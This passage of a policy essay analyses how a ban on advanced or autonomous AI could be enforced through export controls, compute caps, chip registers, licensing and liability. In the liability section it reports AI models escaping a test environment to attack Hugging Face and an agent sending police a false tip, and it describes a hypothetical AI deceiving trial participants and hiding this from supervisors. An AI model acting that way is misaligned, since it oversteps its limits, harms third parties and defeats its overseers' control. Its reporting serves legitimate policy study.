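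Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that a "significant" amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share work. At the speed assumed earlier, 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, 758 H100s would need 52 years to repeat the training run of Grok 4. To do it in 90 days, a Chinese lab would have to rent from about 210 unlinked data centres, each just below the limit, and somehow make them work together. The limit is therefore far below what frontier training needs, but it leaves room for smaller runs, since 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days.

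American export controls reach a data centre in Singapore because they apply to chips wherever they are. The controls cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and they apply again if an owner resells the chips or starts using them for a restricted purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true even if the owner had no part in the original sale. In effect, the rule extends licensing from export to resale and cloud rental.

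It also means that many foreign cloud providers must do KYC to comply with the law. They have to trace who owns each large customer, directly or indirectly, because a subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese. On its face, this doesn't require knowing what the customer is computing. But a provider that wants to use the exemption for recommendation systems has a reason to ask, because it needs to know what the chips are for.

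Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion. If the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter only has to file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Two companies opening similar data centres in the same Malaysian town could therefore face different requirements because of where they are headquartered.

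It is too early to know how well the November rule works. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a lab has reasons to exaggerate or play down its dependence on them. If the report is right, requiring a licence for cloud rental can slow a capable developer considerably without stopping it.

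These export rules do not limit what an American company does at home. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on exports, re-exports and transfers within other countries. A lab in Texas does not need an export licence to train a model on chips in Texas, however large or autonomous the model is. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export model weights, but the government never enforced that requirement, and the November rule formally removed it.

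Congress would have to pass a new law to enforce a domestic ban through licences. It could borrow much of the export rules, including their unit of measurement, their treatment of linked data centres and their checks on ownership. But the export rules are meant to keep compute from particular foreigners, and a ban would have to deny it for a particular use. A provider can use company records to establish a customer's nationality, but not to establish whether the customer is training an autonomous agent.

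### Proposals to limit training

Aguirre would first have companies measure the compute behind their large models in a standard way and report it, so that governments could limit it. He would then ban training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training cap is twice the estimate for Grok 4, and the largest runs of 2026 may already have reached it. The running cap is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Below both caps, he would regulate systems more strictly the more they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

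The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wants a limit a thousand times lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for it, article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto. The main limits on training are:

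- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance.
- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval.

The approval procedure is much more demanding than an export licence. The developer gives its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors go to the data centre, where both must approve the run in writing before it starts. The code may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

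Inspectors can enforce this only if they know where the chips are. The draft would therefore give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and place it in a declared site. The register would record the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and countries would update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Private companies could keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it over the internet.

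Owners could keep running existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could allow inference but hinder training by limiting cable speeds. They could also measure power use, install cameras or repeat a declared computation to check the result. Scher and colleagues concede that the technology for remote checks is immature and that most sites would need inspectors on the premises at first.

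Both proposals use FLOP as the measure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. As a result, neither targets autonomous AI precisely. A cap forbids a huge model that only translates text, unless the authorities grant an exception, which MIRI's draft allows for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But neither cap stops someone from turning an older model into an agent with scaffolding.

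By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft leaves these in use because, in August 2025, MIRI did not think running them would do much to bring about superintelligence. That judgement has become harder to defend. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. Scher and colleagues accept that if existing models can automate much of AI research, a treaty must also control inference, by more invasive means.

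Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes less than Aguirre or MIRI, but more than the law now requires. In the June essay, he described transparency laws and export controls as worthwhile but "not enough". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law for the leading labs. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the labs with employee-like access. The government could block risky training runs. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

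The power to block a training run is the part of Amodei's plan that most resembles a licence. It would amount to a licence if a lab had to wait for approval before starting. If the lab could start unless someone objected, the government would have to notice the danger in time. Amodei does not propose a ban, and he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His plan would still put in place much of what a ban needs, because officials with evaluators inside a lab would know about its training runs before they began.

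In the meantime the United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

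The companies on that list include most of the leading labs and the largest chip designer. But the accord does not require them to get an authority's permission before a training run. If an auditor discovers a dangerous run, the company can continue it, though doing so would damage its reputation and perhaps its standing with the government. The accord may be more useful as preparation for licensing, since a future authority would need experienced auditors and standards for them to apply.

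### How low the threshold has to be

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters follows from the training limit, because these clusters must be too slow to complete a forbidden run in any useful time. It looks extreme beside the 160,000 H100s that a frontier run needs.

At 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 16 H100s perform 6.4×10¹⁵ FLOP per second and need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the developer uses faster 8-bit numbers and keeps the chips busy half the time. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need a month at the slower rate and 12 days at the faster one. If such clusters could go unregistered, the ban on large runs would depend on their owners' honesty.

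A low threshold covers many more owners. No public register of AI chips exists, so the number of owners at each size can only be roughly estimated. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five largest American ones held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that there are ten times as many owners at one-tenth the size, so that each tenfold range of sizes contains the same total number of chips. Spreading the 5.8 million over holdings of between 16 and a million chips then gives the estimates in the table. The ceiling is the number of owners there would be if everyone outside the top five held exactly the threshold amount. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' assessment of how easily governments could find clusters of each size.

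| Register clusters above | Time for that cluster to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated owners | Ceiling | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 10 | 60 | Easy |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 60 | 600 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 500 | 6,000 | Unclear |
| 100 H100s | 9 months | 5,000 | 60,000 | Hard below this size |
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 33,000 | 360,000 | Likely to be challenging |

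The estimates depend heavily on the assumed sizes and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They are also out of date, because Nvidia's output in 2026 alone was on course to exceed the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even so, a rule for clusters of 16 chips would clearly cover far more owners than a rule for frontier runs, with tens of thousands of universities, hospitals, banks, small start-ups and others affected instead of a handful of companies.

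The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. A register with a threshold of 1,000 H100s would be roughly similar in size, while a threshold of 16 would make it dozens of times larger. MIRI's plan to move small clusters into big data centres would reduce the number of sites to inspect, but not the number of owners who have to comply. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with the largest sites and working down over the following weeks, but warn that this would give people time to hide the smaller ones.

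Even the lowest threshold in the table would leave most private individuals unaffected, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and nobody assembles that much computing power by accident. But enforcing a threshold that low would probably require the cooperation of more than the handful of companies that Aguirre says would be enough for limits near the frontier.

Rented chips also complicate licensing. A run of 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft requires approval, takes 16 H100s one to three weeks. Any cloud customer with a research budget can pay for that, so far more people could apply for training licences than own clusters. Sending an American and a Chinese inspector to each run would be impractical unless very few people applied or the authorities exempted whole classes of work.

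The limit of 16 H100s also protects some parts of the ban better than others. MIRI's draft forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach that in six months, or in about ten weeks on the faster assumption, if the model were small enough to fit in the cluster's memory. Further training is a common way to make a model better at acting on its own, so this gap matters more for a ban on autonomous AI than for a ban on superintelligence. Lowering the limit to 8 H100s, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would only double the time needed.

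Developers could also try to get around the limit by splitting a project across several clusters. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s contain 320 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if they could work together efficiently. The draft forbids this by counting chips networked for a shared job as one cluster. Such a network would be hard to find, since each site would draw only about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as 19 American homes. Sales records would be the best evidence, as with a frontier run split across sites. The draft is surprisingly lenient here, since it calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales but does not require them to register every chip.

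A government has to choose between a threshold that is easy to enforce and one that is hard to evade. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, it could probably find every cluster above it, but the owner of a slightly smaller, unregistered cluster could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a few days. If the dangerous level is nearer to Aguirre's 10²⁷, the choice is much easier, because 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to get there. The size of the licensing system therefore depends mostly on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Nobody knows that amount, and it falls as methods improve.

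### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics have long objected that licences would help the companies that already lead. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the market, and that relying on a few models would make the world more fragile because those models would share the same flaws. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to a few approved organisations gives those organisations power over everyone else.

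Amodei's plan has met the same objection. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his proposals. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Amodei's commercial interest in the rules for his industry is a reason to examine the plan closely, but it doesn't show that the plan would favour Anthropic.

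Supporters of licensing have a fair answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection when the threshold is near the frontier, but the answer gets weaker as the threshold comes down. The chips for a run like Grok 4's cost about $5.5 billion, so the cost of a licence application is trivial by comparison, and a start-up that can't afford the chips loses nothing if the law also requires a licence. If the threshold is 16 chips, a small company with $500,000 of hardware might have to hire a compliance officer, wait for inspectors and move its machines into somebody else's data centre, while Google could spread the same costs over millions of chips.

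Advocates of a ban can also reply that they want to stop the leading companies, not favour them. If nobody may train above the cap, the largest labs lose the most, because only they could have done so. That holds for future models, but for existing ones a cap such as MIRI's could entrench the leaders more firmly than any licence. The owners of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP could go on selling access to them, and no newcomer could lawfully train a competitor. The many open-weight models above the limit would provide some competition, but the best hosted models would have no new rivals until the ban ended.

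Regulators could reduce these effects by exempting small firms from fees, setting deadlines for decisions, or requiring the owners of large models to offer access on equal terms. They would find it harder to give up the easier enforcement that comes with a concentrated market. A licensing authority can watch five labs closely but five hundred only superficially, so each new competitor makes its work harder. An agency charged with preventing dangerous training would have its own reasons to prefer a market with few companies, even if no company lobbied for one.

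## Liability as enforcement after the fact

A licensing authority can stop a training run only if it knows the run is happening. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, can work without that knowledge. If a company expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain, it has a reason to obey even without inspections. Legislators can also set up liability faster. Aguirre points out that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, whereas a law on who pays for AI harm need not wait for detailed technical standards.

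### Forms of liability

Under negligence, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness, so the victim has to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Both must pay for injuries they cause, however careful they were, because American courts class such activities as "abnormally dangerous".

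Under joint and several liability, a victim harmed by several parties can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party then has to recover the others' shares. Suppose a lab is 70 per cent to blame for $10 million of damage and the company hosting its model is 30 per cent to blame. If the lab goes bankrupt, the host has to pay the full $10 million instead of $3 million.

Negligence law is poorly suited to enforcing a ban because it covers how an activity is carried out rather than whether it should happen at all. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that present American law doesn't count refraining from building an AI system as a reasonable precaution, so the victim has to name something the company should have done differently while building it. A statutory ban would help, since in most American states breaking a safety law can itself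 count as negligence, but the victim would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm.

### Who does the watching

Liability shifts detection from the state to people who already have the information or a reason to look for it. A lab that expects to pay for its models' actions will want to test them and keep logs. Its insurer will want to see the results before setting a premium. Victims have a reason to find out who harmed them, and once they sue, a court can make the company hand over internal documents. Employees who know about a forbidden project can report it, especially if the law protects them from dismissal.

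An incident in 2026 shows how well enforcement after the fact has worked so far. In mid-July, two OpenAI models under test left their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

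In a second case, nobody noticed for months. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system flagged as spam. Anthropic apparently discovered both incidents only when it searched back through its logs. The company had the evidence but had not looked hard enough for it, and stricter liability would give it a reason to look sooner. Companies might also respond by keeping fewer logs, unless the law rewards good records.

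### Aguirre's scheme

Aguirre thinks negligence law is inadequate for advanced AI. Many companies may contribute to a system that none of them fully understands, so fault is hard to trace. Lawsuits take years and may end in fines too small to matter to a large company. He would reserve the harshest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose that creating or operating such a system count as an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict, joint and several liability for any harm the model does. This liability would fall on those who create or host the model, but not on its end users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would carry criminal penalties.

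A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any of five safe harbours:

- **Small.** The model's compute is below a threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps, so at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second for running it.
- **Weak.** It performs below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.
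- **Passive.** It can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
- **Safe.** The developer can prove that it is safe and controllable, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

To claim a safe harbour, the developer would write a safety case (a documented argument that the system qualifies), and an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve it. For the first safe harbour, credible estimates of compute would be enough. Aguirre hopes that companies will respond by building tools that qualify and holding off on full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. Companies would also benefit from keeping records, because a claim needs good documentation.

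The safe harbour for small models fits poorly with a ban on autonomous AI, because a model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP could qualify however autonomous its scaffolding made it. The appendixes close one loophole: when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training compute counts towards the total. Legislators could also lower the threshold, but that would expose more developers to strict liability.

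Aguirre also wants judges to be able to order a halt to training or operation that clearly endangers the public. They could issue such an order, called an injunction, before any harm occurs, but someone would have to know about the project and bring evidence of the danger to court.

### When the threat of payment deters

A developer who cares only about money will obey the ban if:

probability of liability × the smaller of harm and assets > gain from breaking the rule

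The probability is the chance that the breach causes harm, the victims trace it to the developer, and a court agrees with them. Assets matter because nobody can collect more than the defendant has. As Weil explains in Noema, a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to keep the harm from growing.

Two invented cases show how much this matters. A company with $100 billion in assets could gain $5 billion by secretly training a forbidden model. A developer with $2 million could gain $1 million by turning a copied model into a forbidden agent. Either breach would cause $50 billion in harm. The company has a 50 per cent chance of being held liable, since few others could have trained such a model and its own staff might talk. The developer's chance of being held liable is 10 per cent, because many thousands of people could have done the same thing.

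| | Large company | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100 billion | $2 million |
| Harm | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Most that victims can collect | $50 billion | $2 million |
| Probability of liability | 50% | 10% |
| Expected payment | $25 billion | $200,000 |
| Gain from the breach | $5 billion | $1 million |
| Probability needed to deter | Over 10% | Over 50% |

The company expects to lose five times what it would gain from a breach, while the developer expects to lose only a fifth of the gain. Better detective work would have limited effect, because the developer can lose at most a $2 million fortune, which is 0.004 per cent of the harm. Even with a 50 per cent chance of being held liable, the developer would break even. Liability therefore works best in a concentrated industry, where the suspects are few and all have a lot to lose. Frontier training in 2026 fits that description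 much better than building agents does.

A large company could try to get the small developer's advantages by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. Joint and several liability helps prevent this if the law treats the parent as one of the creators. Criminal penalties help with both kinds of defendant, since prison deters people with no money to lose.

The result for the large company also depends on the assumption that the breach is certain to cause harm. If only one breach in fifty did so, the probability of liability would fall to 1 per cent and the expected payment to $500 million, and breaking the ban would be profitable. An economist might accept this outcome, because the expected harm of $1 billion would be less than the company's gain of $5 billion. Supporters of a ban would object, because they want to forbid the act however much it earns, and liability alone only puts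 a price on it.

### Harm too large to pay

Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes making the company pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. The court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part, hides this from its supervisors, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant a further $20 million.

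American courts could not easily do this today. They generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The award in his example is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

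A harder problem is that the method depends on near misses. If only one in ten systems that carried this risk led to a lawsuit, companies would on average pay $200 million for each $2 billion of risk. Weil accepts that his plan works badly if near misses are rare. In the discussion under his summary, he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. He would reduce this danger by tying the award to how closely the accident was related to the catastrophic risk.

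He would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A cautious insurer would then have a say before anyone used the model, because a company couldn't proceed without either a policy or enough capital to replace one. For a system with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an insurer would have to charge at least $50 million. The large company could easily pay this premium, which the small developer couldn't afford. But insurers have limited funds too, and no plausible policy would cover the worst outcomes.

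Compulsory insurance is a form of licensing in which a private company makes the decision. Weil himself calls it a hybrid. It also needs its own enforcement, because someone who plans to break a ban won't apply for a policy.

### Missing evidence and missing defendants

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to prove causation. This is easier with hosted models because the owner can keep a record of what the model did. But the causal chain can still be too long for any court to impose liability. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model's weights, Chinese labs learn from them, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its rushed system hurts someone. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly make it pay.

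Liability is harder to enforce when harm crosses borders. Suppose an agent from a lab in a country without a ban disables a French hospital's computers and patients die. A French court can award damages, but unless the other country cooperates, it can only collect from what the lab owns within its reach. Liability therefore mainly deters labs that earn money or own data centres in Europe. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. He adds that liability starts to fail if governments take over the labs.

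Modified open-weight models combine all of these difficulties. A lab publishes weights, a stranger removes the safeguards and turns the model into an agent, and the agent causes harm. The stranger may be anonymous, abroad or poor, so the victims will seek compensation from the lab. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a bioweapon. Under Aguirre's scheme, a model that strangers can easily make autonomous would not qualify as passive. For safety rules, he advises assuming that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model.

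Such a rule would influence only what labs publish next. Kahn lists possible damage to open-source AI as one drawback of strict liability. There may also be nobody to sue. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability does not cover AI agents that have no owner.

### Whether chip makers and cloud providers should pay

Making suppliers liable as well can provide a defendant with money. Aguirre's scheme covers companies that host a model, but he does not say whether that includes a cloud provider that only rents out chips. One argument for including the provider is that it has the assets the small developer lacks and can cut off the developer's access to chips.

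If a cloud provider shared liability for the small developer's breach, its expected payment would be 10 per cent of $50 billion, or $5 billion. Even if only one small customer in 100,000 committed such a breach, the provider's expected loss would be $50,000 per small customer. It would have to charge more, turn small customers away or inspect their work. The first two would favour large companies, and the third would bring back the intrusion that supplier control is meant to avoid.

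The case for holding chip makers liable is weaker. They generally can't see how customers use their chips, so liability would mostly raise prices. Joint and several liability also adds less money than one might hope. Weil estimates that it raises the largest harm a court could make companies pay for by less than a factor of ten.

Negligence is probably the better standard for suppliers. A cloud provider would pay damages only if it had skipped the required checks on a customer or ignored an obvious warning. Suppliers would know what they had to do and have a reason to do it, but victims would go uncompensated when a customer deceived a careful provider.

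### The law in late 2026

The EU has dropped the proposed law that would have helped most in cases where the cause of harm is unclear. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's system had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

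A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested making companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

A broader EU directive remains, under which software counts as a product from 9 December 2026 and its makers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay when the agent injures someone, but not when it loses a customer's money. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that makers are liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software.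 Member states have to write the directive into national law, and five days before the deadline Austria's parliament had not received a government bill.

Product liability is poorly suited to enforcing a ban because it mainly covers things that companies sell. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a secretly trained model may never go on sale. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

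In the United States, liability law comes mostly from state court decisions. Porcaro urges those courts to treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which they could do without waiting for legislation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year. Neither gives victims a new right to sue, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial compared with a gain of $5 billion. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

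Congress had several liability proposals before it in the autumn of 2026:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
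- Other senators discussed a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closest to what a ban on autonomous AI would need, because it concerns agents and includes criminal penalties. But it punishes hacking, so a company whose agents do no damage could keep building them.

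Courts have not yet settled who is liable for the actions of an autonomous agent. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), Hugging Face is not pursuing legal action for now, although its head, Clement Delangue, wants companies held accountable. Liability relies on victims to enforce the rules, so it fails when they have reasons not to sue.

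The older cases concern chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide to proceed against both Character.AI, which ran the chatbot, and its partner Google. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational difficulties (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Investors had once valued the company at a billion dollars (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. Character.AI also had trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits only partly explain the bankruptcy. The case shows how quickly an AI company's assets can shrink, and why victims want to sue a richer partner too.

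### What needs prior permission

Weil wants AI governance to rely mainly on liability, with regulation filling the gaps. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want the reverse. Aguirre is closer to them: he would use liability first because it is quick, but he writes that it is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk". Aguirre has the better argument on enforcing a ban, because Weil wants liability to make companies weigh risks against benefits, and supporters of a ban don't want companies to make that choice.

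Liability can still do much to enforce a ban, because it gives large companies a reason to police their own staff, refuse suspicious customers and choose tools over agents where either would do. It suits breaches that cause limited, traceable harm, such as fraud or hacking through a hosted model. Governments need to require prior permission for acts whose harm could exceed what the responsible party can pay, or that nobody can undo, such as training a model beyond the capability limit or publishing its weights.

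Some leading labs accept that certain models should need clearance. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company with $100 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage a hundred times over. For a developer with $2 million, the threshold is 500 times what it could pay, so a rule designed for the big labs would leave small developers to a liability system that barely deters them.

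## When control over suppliers becomes surveillance

Sharing liability for its customers' breaches can give a cloud provider a reason to monitor what they are doing. Licensing can have the same effect if the threshold is low. Both make it harder to claim that enforcement through suppliers spares the public from being watched. Aguirre supports that claim by pointing out how few companies would need to cooperate with a government. But a few companies can hold information about a great many people, and one telephone company may have the call records of an entire country.

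### Four questions to ask of any measure

Mass surveillance is the routine collection of information about the conduct or communications of a whole population, without individual suspicion. Four questions help to separate it from ordinary industrial regulation:

- Does the measure record the conduct of companies or of private people?
- How many people does it cover?
- Does it record quantities, such as chips and hours of use, or content, such as what somebody typed?
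- Does the authority need grounds to suspect someone before it looks?

A measure is mass surveillance when it covers private people, in large numbers, without suspicion. A restaurant inspection needs no suspicion, but few people mind because the inspector is checking a business that has chosen to serve the public. A wiretap is not mass surveillance either, even though it records the most private content there is, because police in a democracy normally need a judge's permission and a particular suspect. Mass surveillance is worse when it records content, but data without content can also reveal a lot. For example, a list of whom someone phoned, and when, may reveal an illness or an affair.

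### From chip registers to personal devices

The table lists six ways to enforce a ban, ordered roughly by how much they reveal about private individuals. The numbers of chip owners are the estimates given earlier for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Whose conduct | How many | What it records | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owners of AI chips | About 60 above 10,000 H100s, 33,000 above 16 | Quantity | No |
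| Data-centre inspection | Operators and labs | Hundreds of sites, or thousands at low thresholds | Mostly quantity | No |
| Cloud KYC | Customers who rent chips | Few at high thresholds, very many at low ones | Identity and quantity | No |
| Classification of computing jobs | The same customers | The same | Type and amount of work | No |
| Reading what users send to models | Users of hosted models | Potentially all of them | Content | No |
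| Checking personal devices | Owners of phones and computers | Nearly everyone | Content | Yes for a police search, no for routine scanning |

A chip register is much like a register of aircraft. Even at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, it would contain hardly any households.

Inspectors in a data centre mostly look at machines, cables and electricity meters. MIRI's draft would also have them approve training runs and give them access to the training data, which can include private individuals' messages and photographs. The rules would therefore have to specify what inspectors may open and copy.

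Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the first measure on the list that could cover many individuals. The American rule on remote access sets a threshold so high that nearly every customer it covers is a company. But a KYC rule with a threshold low enough to cover the smallest runs that need approval under MIRI's draft would also record students and hobbyists. The government would then have a list of people who do AI research, a mild form of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

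Cloud providers can classify jobs without reading customers' files. They already have most of the technical information needed to tell how much compute a customer used and whether the job was large-scale training or inference. A provider that doesn't know what a customer is training could still report that the training ran for nine days on 2,000 chips.

The trouble comes from customers who disguise their work. Many training methods now make a model produce large amounts of text and learn from it, so part of a training run looks like inference from outside. Electricity use is also an unreliable guide, since one experimenter made a chip's power draw trace the outline of a reclining man while it trained a model. The surest way to establish what a chip computed is to repeat the computation with the same input, which in a data centre that runs a chatbot means using people's messages.

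A government that routinely read what people send to models would be conducting mass surveillance. Whether a ban requires this depends on what it forbids. A government can enforce a cap on training without reading anyone's messages. But if the law lets people use a model as an assistant and forbids them to run it as an autonomous agent, an inspector may have to know what the user asked it to do. There would be reason to search personal devices only for models that people run on their own hardware.

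The claim that nobody has to watch the public is therefore sound for a ban on very large training runs, weaker for a ban on small ones, and doubtful for a ban on autonomous agents.

### Plan A's chip rules

People have argued in detail about one set of such controls, those in Plan A from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies keep training models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. This isn't a ban, but a government enforcing one would want most of the same controls.

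Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would all have to register and admit inspectors. Astral Codex Ten lists the other chip rules:

- Buyers need permission to resell their chips.
- Data centres that house the chips protect themselves well against cyberattacks.
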